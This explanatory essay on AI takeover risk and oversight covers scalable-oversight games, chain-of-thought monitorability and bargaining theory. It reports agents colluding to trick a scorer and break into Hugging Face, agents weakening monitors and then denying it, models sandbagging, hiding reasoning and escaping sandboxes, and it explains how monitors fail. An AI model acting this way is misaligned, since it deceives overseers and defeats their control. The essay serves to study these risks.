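Each additional AI increases the danger if one rogue AI can win before the others react, but makes people much safer if an attack succeeds only when every AI joins or stands aside. The figures for 2, 5 and 10 AIs assume that their motives are independent, which is unlikely if a few companies train them by similar methods. Copies of one AI provide no check if they share the same goals.

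AIs could also cooperate against people, as the agents in the July break-in did to get around their restrictions. Even rivals might do so, since the European powers of the late nineteenth century watched one another closely and still negotiated over how to divide Africa among themselves. A balance of power protects those who have some power to contribute to it, so human safety would depend on at least some strong AIs wanting people to be safe.

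### Lessons from ecology

Species with conflicting needs often live near one another without any agreement. One argument from ecology treats these relations as a guide to how a misaligned AI would behave towards people, and divides the peaceful ones into three kinds:

| Relation | Example | What holds it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | People protect bees, which pollinate their crops | Each side is useful to the other | A cheaper substitute |
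| Conflict avoidance | Swimmers keep away from jellyfish | Fighting costs more than keeping clear | A cheap way to win |
| Indifference | People take no notice of most plankton | Only the absence of a clash | A project that needs the same space or resources |

According to this argument, coexistence is far more common than extermination, and there is no reason to expect superior intelligence to change that. A technology that made it easier to wipe out jellyfish might also make it easier to avoid them. An AI that wanted electricity could seize the power stations, but it could also share them or find a better source of energy.

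The proportions are little help in predicting what happens when interests clash. People leave countless plankton species alone, but they have destroyed many forest species by clearing land for farms. Humans live on land and use electricity that an AI might want, so their position may be closer to that of the forest species. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who debated Sutton in 2023, said there was "virtually zero" historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be nearly true of deliberate extermination, but people wiped out the dodo and the great auk without meaning to, and an AI's indifference would not protect humans from being wiped out in the same way.

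### The co-evolution model

Chakraborty (2026) expresses the comparison with mutualism as equations in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In these equations, each human and each AI has scores for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI also has a score for its freedom to develop.

The coupling term measures how well each side's supplies match the other's needs. For each pair of a human and an AI, the model scores the match in both directions from 0 to 1, averages the two scores and multiplies the result by the pair's amount of contact. If an AI supplies exactly the medical advice a patient wants but the patient has nothing the AI needs, the average is 0.5. With contact of 0.8, the coupling is 0.4. The match depends on the mix of goods but not on the quantity, so someone offering one watt of electricity to an AI that wanted a billion would count as an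 almost perfect match.

Governance acts as a brake. One part of it restrains the AI's development, and another penalises changes that would be hard to reverse. In a simplified version with one human and one AI that both have the score *x*, the score changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *ax* − *x*³

Here *b* is support from outside, *x*³ prevents runaway growth, and *a* is self-regulation plus governance plus conflict, minus coupling. The table sets *b* at 0.1:

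| Self-regulation | Governance | Conflict | Coupling | *a* | Stable values of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | −1.3 | 1.18 and −1.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

When *a* is positive, there is only one value at which *x* stops changing, and *x* moves towards it from any starting point. When coupling outweighs the other terms, there can be two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. Stronger governance restores a single stable outcome, but it is not as good as the better of the two.

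Chakraborty proves the same for the full model. If self-regulation, governance and conflict together outweigh coupling, there is one equilibrium and every path leads to it. The stability comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured whether governance outweighs coupling in any real society. As the last two rows of the table show, more conflict stabilises the model just as more governance does, because conflict in the equations pulls every score towards zero. A stable equilibrium also need not be a good one, because Chakraborty uses "coexistence equilibrium" for any point at which the scores stop changing. If support from outside were zero and the stability condition held, everyone's score would settle at zero.

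Chakraborty also simulated a smaller version of the model from a grid of 1,225 starting points, varying the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination, and 7.0 per cent to a state of little benefit to either side. If the theorem's condition had held in this simulation, every starting point would have led to the same outcome. With the usual starting values, removing governance cut an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320, and too much governance cut it to 0.352 by holding back the AI. Chakraborty says the simulations are not measurements of real societies. The percentages depend on which starting points the grid includes, so they are not probabilities. Domination came mainly from points where AI was already highly developed, and a grid with fewer of those would have shown more coexistence.

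## Whether oversight keeps up with capability

A bargain with AI, a safety case and an off switch all depend on somebody noticing when an AI misbehaves. In scalable oversight, weaker humans or AIs supervise a more capable AI. Pessimists expect this supervision to fall behind, because a more capable system does things that are harder to understand and is better at hiding them. Aguirre argues that it may also act too fast for anyone to follow. Optimists expect supervision to improve along with AI, because the progress that produces a stronger system also produces a stronger assistant for checking it.

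Neither side thinks an unaided person could supervise a superintelligence. They disagree about whether extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system being supervised, which researchers can partly test with existing models.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested it with games between AI models. One model, the "Guard", tries to prevent misbehaviour, and another, the "Houdini", tries to get away with it. They played many models against one another and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for its skill as a Guard and one for its skill as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' scores. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

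P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points weaker, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins one game in 11.

| How much weaker the Guard is | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 per cent |
| 100 points | 36 per cent |
| 200 points | 24 per cent |
| 400 points | 9 per cent |
| 800 points | 1 per cent |

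Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range. A toddler can't play chess at all, and two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however clever they are. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they found the winning strategy. If some kinds of oversight have a similar ceiling, a superintelligence would have no advantage there over a merely competent opponent.

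They then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Who gains more from extra intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates other players while posing as one of them | Discusses with the other villagers whom to vote out | Guard |
| Debate | Argues for one answer to a question against a rival debater | Judges which answer is correct | Guard |
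| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | Inspects the program for hidden flaws | Houdini |
| Wargames | Plans an escape from an imaginary AI company | Plans how to stop it, while a third model decides what happens | Guard |

In three of the four games, extra intelligence helped the overseer more than its opponent, as optimists would predict. The fourth is less worrying than it looks, because more capable Houdinis did better by producing a working flaw more often. They were no better at hiding flaws from the Guard.

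### Supervision in steps

A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger system in steps. A trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail.

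Suppose that the system to be supervised is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
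| 400 points | 9 per cent | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 800 points | 50 per cent | 83 per cent | 88 per cent | 87 per cent |

In the first row, extra steps only make oversight worse, because the Guard is the weaker player at every step. In the other rows, extra steps help a great deal, up to a point. Working upwards in steps is therefore worthwhile only if catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it when both sides are equally capable. That condition is a more precise version of the optimists' claim, and it may hold for only some tasks.

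Using the ratings they had measured, Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. Debate's figure is just above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by tossing a coin, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The two lowest figures are close to the 9 per cent in the Elo example only by coincidence, because that example assumed a 400-point gap in skill at the game itself, while these estimates assume the same gap in general ability. All four estimates fall as the gap widens.

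These failure rates are far higher than those accepted for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, require fewer than one aviation death per 100,000 hours of flight. Engels and colleagues point out that if developers had to repeat the exercise regularly, the risk of permanently losing control would accumulate.

### What the games leave out

The percentages do not measure how likely people are to lose control of a real system. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden flaws were often obvious to a human reader. Two debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge, which the game did not allow. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the estimates assume the trends in their ratings continue in a straight line with no ceiling.

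Some of these simplifications make oversight look too hard, since a real developer can restrict what a system has access to, examine its internal workings and run several monitors at once. Others make it look too easy. The calculation treats each step as independent, but a flaw that one model passes to its successor could defeat every later overseer. A real adversary could also look for the task its overseers were worst at. The more useful results are the comparison between overseer and overseen and the finding that it varies so much from task to task.

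Oversight can do better when the overseers can restrict the stronger system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had several weaker overseers score each action a stronger agent proposed. Their method adds up the differences between these scores and the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing, to get a penalty, Δ. It then chooses the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where *U* is the agent's own score for the action and λ is the weight given to caution.

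After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5 per cent, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. This pushes the long-run rate of harm towards 5 per cent. On a set of software tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target.

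This is good evidence that an overseer needn't be as capable as the system it restrains. But λ can adjust only if somebody recognises harm after it happens. The guarantee also covers an average, so a catastrophe would count as just one harmful action.

Experiments with human overseers have been less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions and let them consult GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

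Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment. They found that the human participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might be a better assistant. But people tend to trust a system that is usually right, and a more reliable model could strengthen that tendency.

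### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers now rely heavily on AI monitors that read other AI systems' chains of thought, the reasoning those systems write out as they work. A chain of thought often reveals that a model is about to cheat. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

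OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

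The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80. If they flagged Astra 40 times, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitors still catching 80 per cent, or in 100 tasks, with the monitors catching only 40 per cent. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also better at staying within its limits, which supports the first explanation. But a fall in the number of flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when people can see less of a model's reasoning.

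AISI found a similar trend across several developers' models. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had tracked these foundations through tests of unreleased models and found that many of the foundations were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

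According to AISI figures reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. As models solve harder problems silently, their written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring them. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

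AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

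Part of the decline comes from design choices. Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which repeats some of its internal processing and so can do more work without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If companies can choose how readable their models' reasoning is, they could in principle stop the decline, though their models might be somewhat less efficient.

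Tests are also less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on research that OpenAI published in December, describes the company's warning that more capable models notice signs of an artificial test and adapt to what they think developers want. This can also make a model look worse in tests than in real work. OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they were being scored heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

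### What the July incident showed

The break-in at Hugging Face began with tests of hacking skill that many of the agents could not pass honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some of those that reasoned longest took the greatest risks.

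*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, learned in six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, most of them to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though most of these were small tests that a reader would easily notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

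OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Training had rewarded some of the behaviour involved. In one training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as training went on.

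Supervision also failed in simpler ways. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. In late May, a team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious the team's findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test.

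Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a gloomier conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had aimed to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. She expects later groups of agents to cover their tracks better and thinks people may not get another warning this clear.

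In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases that involved monitoring more directly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two agents that were doing ordinary engineering work when they weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. One then denied it to the person it was working for. Neither agent was attacking anything. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation and is investigating whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it.

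### Failures that overseers caught

Other incidents show supervision working. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In one of AISI's own tests, a model's persistent attempts to cheat triggered a security alert before the model did any damage. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found the problem in time. That case is only partly reassuring, because the new model was less honest than its predecessor, even though Astra had been an improvement on Sol.

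OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its newer monitors. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that better supervision could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident. The finding also rests on OpenAI's account, because METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, and the monitors they tested separately that summer were an earlier version. An alert after 30 minutes is useful only if the system takes longer than that to carry out its next serious step.

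Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's work on monitorability, personally considered oversight in the spring "pretty decent" because people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad. He warned that this might be "easy-mode" compared with later, as models became better at subversion and took on tasks that people found harder to understand.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk assessment and agreed that the danger was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. If that is right, the low rating is little evidence of whether the same safeguards would be enough for a more capable model.

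### Poor practice or a limit

Much of the record points to poor practice. OpenAI could have run its monitors in July, and somebody could have acted on the warnings in May. METR and Redwood found that about 10 per cent of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Anthropic checked only 0.2 per cent of some of its traffic, including the tests in which its own models had broken into outside systems. A one-off incident has a one-in-500 chance of appearing in a sample that small, however good the monitor is. Companies can fix problems like these with money and attention, and OpenAI's response time in September suggests it had begun to do so.

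The decline in monitorability is different, because it appeared in tests where the monitors were running. It is evidence of a limit on one method, which is to read what a model writes and trust it to write down what matters. Developers also have methods that don't depend on the model's writing. OpenAI's system, for example, now begins with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Nobody has shown whether such methods will hold up better as models improve. Christiano is pessimistic about penalising models when monitors catch them cheating. He says that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that developers can't yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

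Human attention is a firmer limit. In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November, AISI's leaders said that an average OpenAI researcher now manages nearly 48 hours of work by AI agents every day, up from about four hours at the start of the year (reported in Inc. Russia, 2026). A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it, down from two hours at the start of the year.

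AISI expects companies to hand more of the checking to other AI systems, and warns that errors these systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Nested oversight is therefore becoming ordinary practice before anyone has shown that it works. It also depends on the AI checkers doing their best. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlighted a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Astra can also hide deliberate underperformance when testers instruct it to, so people who rely on it to improve oversight need a way to tell whether a poor result reflects a lack of ability or effort.

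## Whether a bargain survives a growing gap in power

Salib and Goldstein designed their bargain for AI systems that can't be sure of winning a war against humans. Systems that kept improving would eventually be sure of winning, and people would then have less to offer them and less to threaten them with. Whether the bargain lasted would depend on whether a much stronger party still gained from trade and whether anything made it keep its promises.

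### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the reason the weaker side in a trade can be worse at everything and still have something worth buying. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, and each country wants 30 of each:

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
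|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, or two buns per hot dog. Both countries gain because, in the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5.

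If Freedonia became a hundred times faster at both tasks, those ratios would stay the same and trade would still help both countries. But Freedonia would save only 36 seconds of work instead of an hour, and a short delay at the border could waste more time than that. Comparative advantage means the stronger side can gain from trade, but the gain may be too small to influence what it does.

### When land is worth more than labour

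The calculation also assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and that its people survive even if nobody trades with them. Yudkowsky objects that a much stronger party may take their land and their lives. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their hay. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it.

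Suppose that a person's labour is worth 1 unit a day to an AI, while the land and energy that support the person would be worth 5 units a day to it. What happens depends on who controls the land:

| The person's position | What happens |
|---|---|
| Owns the land, and the law protects it | The AI can pay up to 1 a day for the person's work, or up to 5 a day to lease the land |
| Rents the land | The AI bids up to 5 a day for it, and the person, who earns at most 1, falls 4 short |
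| Owns the land, but the AI can seize it freely | The AI gains 5 a day and loses at most 1 a day of labour, so it is at least 4 better off |

As trade theory predicts, the tenant's labour still has a price, but that price may not cover the cost of staying alive. A landowner with secure rights, by contrast, could grow rich by leasing out spare land. People's safety therefore depends less on what they can produce than on whether an AI respects property rights that it is strong enough to ignore.

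### The price of sparing Earth

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies with the example of an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to send it. Offering him a biscuit for the $77 wouldn't help if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

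An AI might not want all the sunlight, but Yudkowsky expects that at least one would, because companies reward persistence and would replace a system content with a single solar panel. He cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target software had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start the software, and retrieved the answer. This shows unusual persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want all the sunlight.

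Readers of the essay pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of his wealth. If an AI devoted 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output to people, they would have about two million times as much energy as Earth receives. So the comparison doesn't refute Christiano's view that even slight concern for humans might be enough. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, and that what he wants matters far more than his $170 billion.

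An AI might care about people a little, but not enough to keep them alive. One reader argued that an AI willing to spend the equivalent of $1 on human survival would not pay a bill of $77, and that the bill would be higher if the AI also wanted the planet's materials. An AI might also care about people without leaving them Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is around five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI could keep people alive somewhere else using far fewer resources than leaving them Earth would take. Others warned that an AI might value a distorted version of humanity and confine people in conditions they would hate.

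A different reply is that an AI may lose more than it gains by killing people. The reader who made this case most fully argued that the AI would have to overcome resistance and break laws and norms, and would gain a reputation for violence among other AIs. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't, because even the small downsides would outweigh the benefits.

In the land example, seizure brings the AI 4 units a day. If the AI lost 10,000 units in seizing the land, it would need 2,500 days, or almost seven years, to make up the loss. If it also gave each day 0.1 per cent less weight than the day before, all its future gains would be worth only 4,000 units, so it would never make up the loss. But a growing gap in power makes seizure more attractive by reducing the loss and raising the gain. If better technology cut the loss to 1,000 units and raised the value of the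 land to 50 units a day, the AI would make up the loss within three weeks.

Another reader argued that an AI with advanced nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself. The first reader expected this technology to arrive gradually enough for society to build defences. The reply that an AI would lose too much by attacking humans is therefore strongest for AI of moderate power.

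### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach one: a party can't bind itself to keep the bargain later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, a rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its declining rival would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

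The same reasoning applies to humans facing an AI that is growing stronger. Suppose that the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans would win a conflict with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 later. The winner takes the prize for every remaining period, and fighting costs each side 0.1. For humans, the expected values are:

Fighting now: 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

Peace: 1 + (0.2 × 1 − 0.1) = 1.1

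In the first period, the AI can offer humans at most 1, the whole prize. In the second period, the AI is strong enough to make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. In Fearon's model, the side that makes such a demand leaves the other only what it could get by fighting, which for humans is 0.1. Humans therefore do better to fight in the first period.

If humans received 1.4 over the two periods and the AI received 0.6, both would do better than by fighting now. The AI expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war at this point. But the agreement would require the AI to leave humans 0.4 of the prize in the second period and keep only 0.6. By then it could expect 0.7 from a fight, so it would have a reason to break the agreement. Humans who foresee this won't accept the agreement, even if the AI is sincere when it promises to comply.

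The rising side in this model does not want to start a war because it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace, although Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Applied to AI, the models imply that the early danger comes from people, who may have a reason to shut down an AI that has done nothing wrong, because of what it could do later.

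An AI that expected this might not wait. Powell shows that an advantage from attacking first can also rule out peace. Suppose that war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, and that two evenly matched sides each win 56 per cent of the time if they attack first and 44 per cent if the other does. Each can expect 50.4 per cent of the original prize by attacking, and these shares add up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. The advantage of moving first could be much larger between humans who can switch an AI off and an AI that can copy itself within minutes.

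### What would make peace the better choice

Changing the numbers in the two-period case shows what peace requires:

| What changes | Fighting now | Peace, at most | Better choice for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.1 | Fight |
| Humans' later chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| Fighting costs each side 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Humans have a credible guarantee of 0.4 later | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
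| Humans' present chance has already fallen to 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Peace |

Peace holds in the last row only because humans have waited too long to gain by fighting. They can still expect no more than 0.1 in the second period.

A slower shift helps if it leaves humans with at least a 0.4 chance of winning later. But spreading the same fall over a longer contest may not help, because humans also have more to lose. If their chance fell from 0.7 to 0.2 over six periods, dropping by 0.1 each time, fighting at the start would be worth 4.1 to humans and peace at most 3.9. A slow shift makes peace easier when the shift stops early, or when both sides care much less about the distant future than about the present.

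Under Powell's general rule, bargaining fails when the rising side's expected gain from using force increases by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the two-period case, the AI's expected gain from force rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and peace also saves 0.2, so the case lies exactly on the boundary. The result then depends on who makes the final offer. If humans made it, they could keep 0.3 in the second period, and peace would be worth 1.3 to them, the same as war. If their later chance of winning fell to 0.1, they would do better to fight at once, whoever made the offer.

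Increasing the losses from war does less to deter humans from attacking than it might seem. When the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the value to humans of fighting now falls by 0.1, but so does the value of peace, because humans get their later share by threatening to fight. The loss has to reach 0.4 before humans gain nothing by attacking.

A guarantee from the AI would preserve the bargain as the gap in power grew if something could enforce it against an AI too strong for the courts, or if the AI's own motives made it keep its word. The guarantee would also have to bind every later version of the AI, which might have different goals.

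A declining state usually can't stop its rival's economy from growing, whereas AI grows stronger largely because people build the next model. Humans could prevent the shift in power by waiting to build that model until they had a guarantee they trusted. But Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses war because it would rather have a large share of a smaller total, and an AI company could make the same kind of choice about building a stronger model. States might also attack a rival that was close to developing superintelligence, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns using Fearon's argument.

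Concessions to AI could also shift power. Powell discusses bargaining over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Fearon proved that if each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, even though each concession leads to further demands. The rising side asks for a little more each time, and giving way is never worse for the other side than fighting. War becomes likely only if a single concession would shift power suddenly. People who gradually handed money, computing power and authority to AI might likewise never reach a point where resistance looked worthwhile.

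### Losing influence without a conflict

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI were trying to gain power. They say economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

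| System | How it depends on people now | How AI could end the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending | AI does the work, so money no longer flows mainly to workers, who then have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need human minds to spread, and very harmful ones tend to disappear along with the communities that adopt them | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas themselves |
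| State | Governments need citizens' taxes, labour, military service and willingness to obey the law | Taxes on AI profits pay for the state, and machines do its work |

Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy a successful one for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for machines. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, which will give employers more reason to use AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would be a poor sign of safety.

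Each system could also weaken people's ability to correct the others. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeeded, they would grow richer and have more to spend next time.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose human income grows by 3 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, people would have about 2.4 times their original income, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100 per cent to 14 per cent. Cheap goods might make them feel rich. But if land and energy prices rose as fast as the economy,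 they would be about 17 times higher, and people could afford only about a seventh as much of either as before. Although nobody had seized anything, people would be in the position of the tenant whose labour is worth 1 and whose land is worth 5.

For the state, the closest comparison is with countries that live on oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens because state revenue doesn't depend on citizens' labour. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and subsidies. Those two countries fit relative disempowerment better, since their citizens live fairly well but have little say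 in government. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. *Position* likewise calls for lawmakers to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to do so. Later governments would still have to choose to keep it, so a version of the commitment problem remains.

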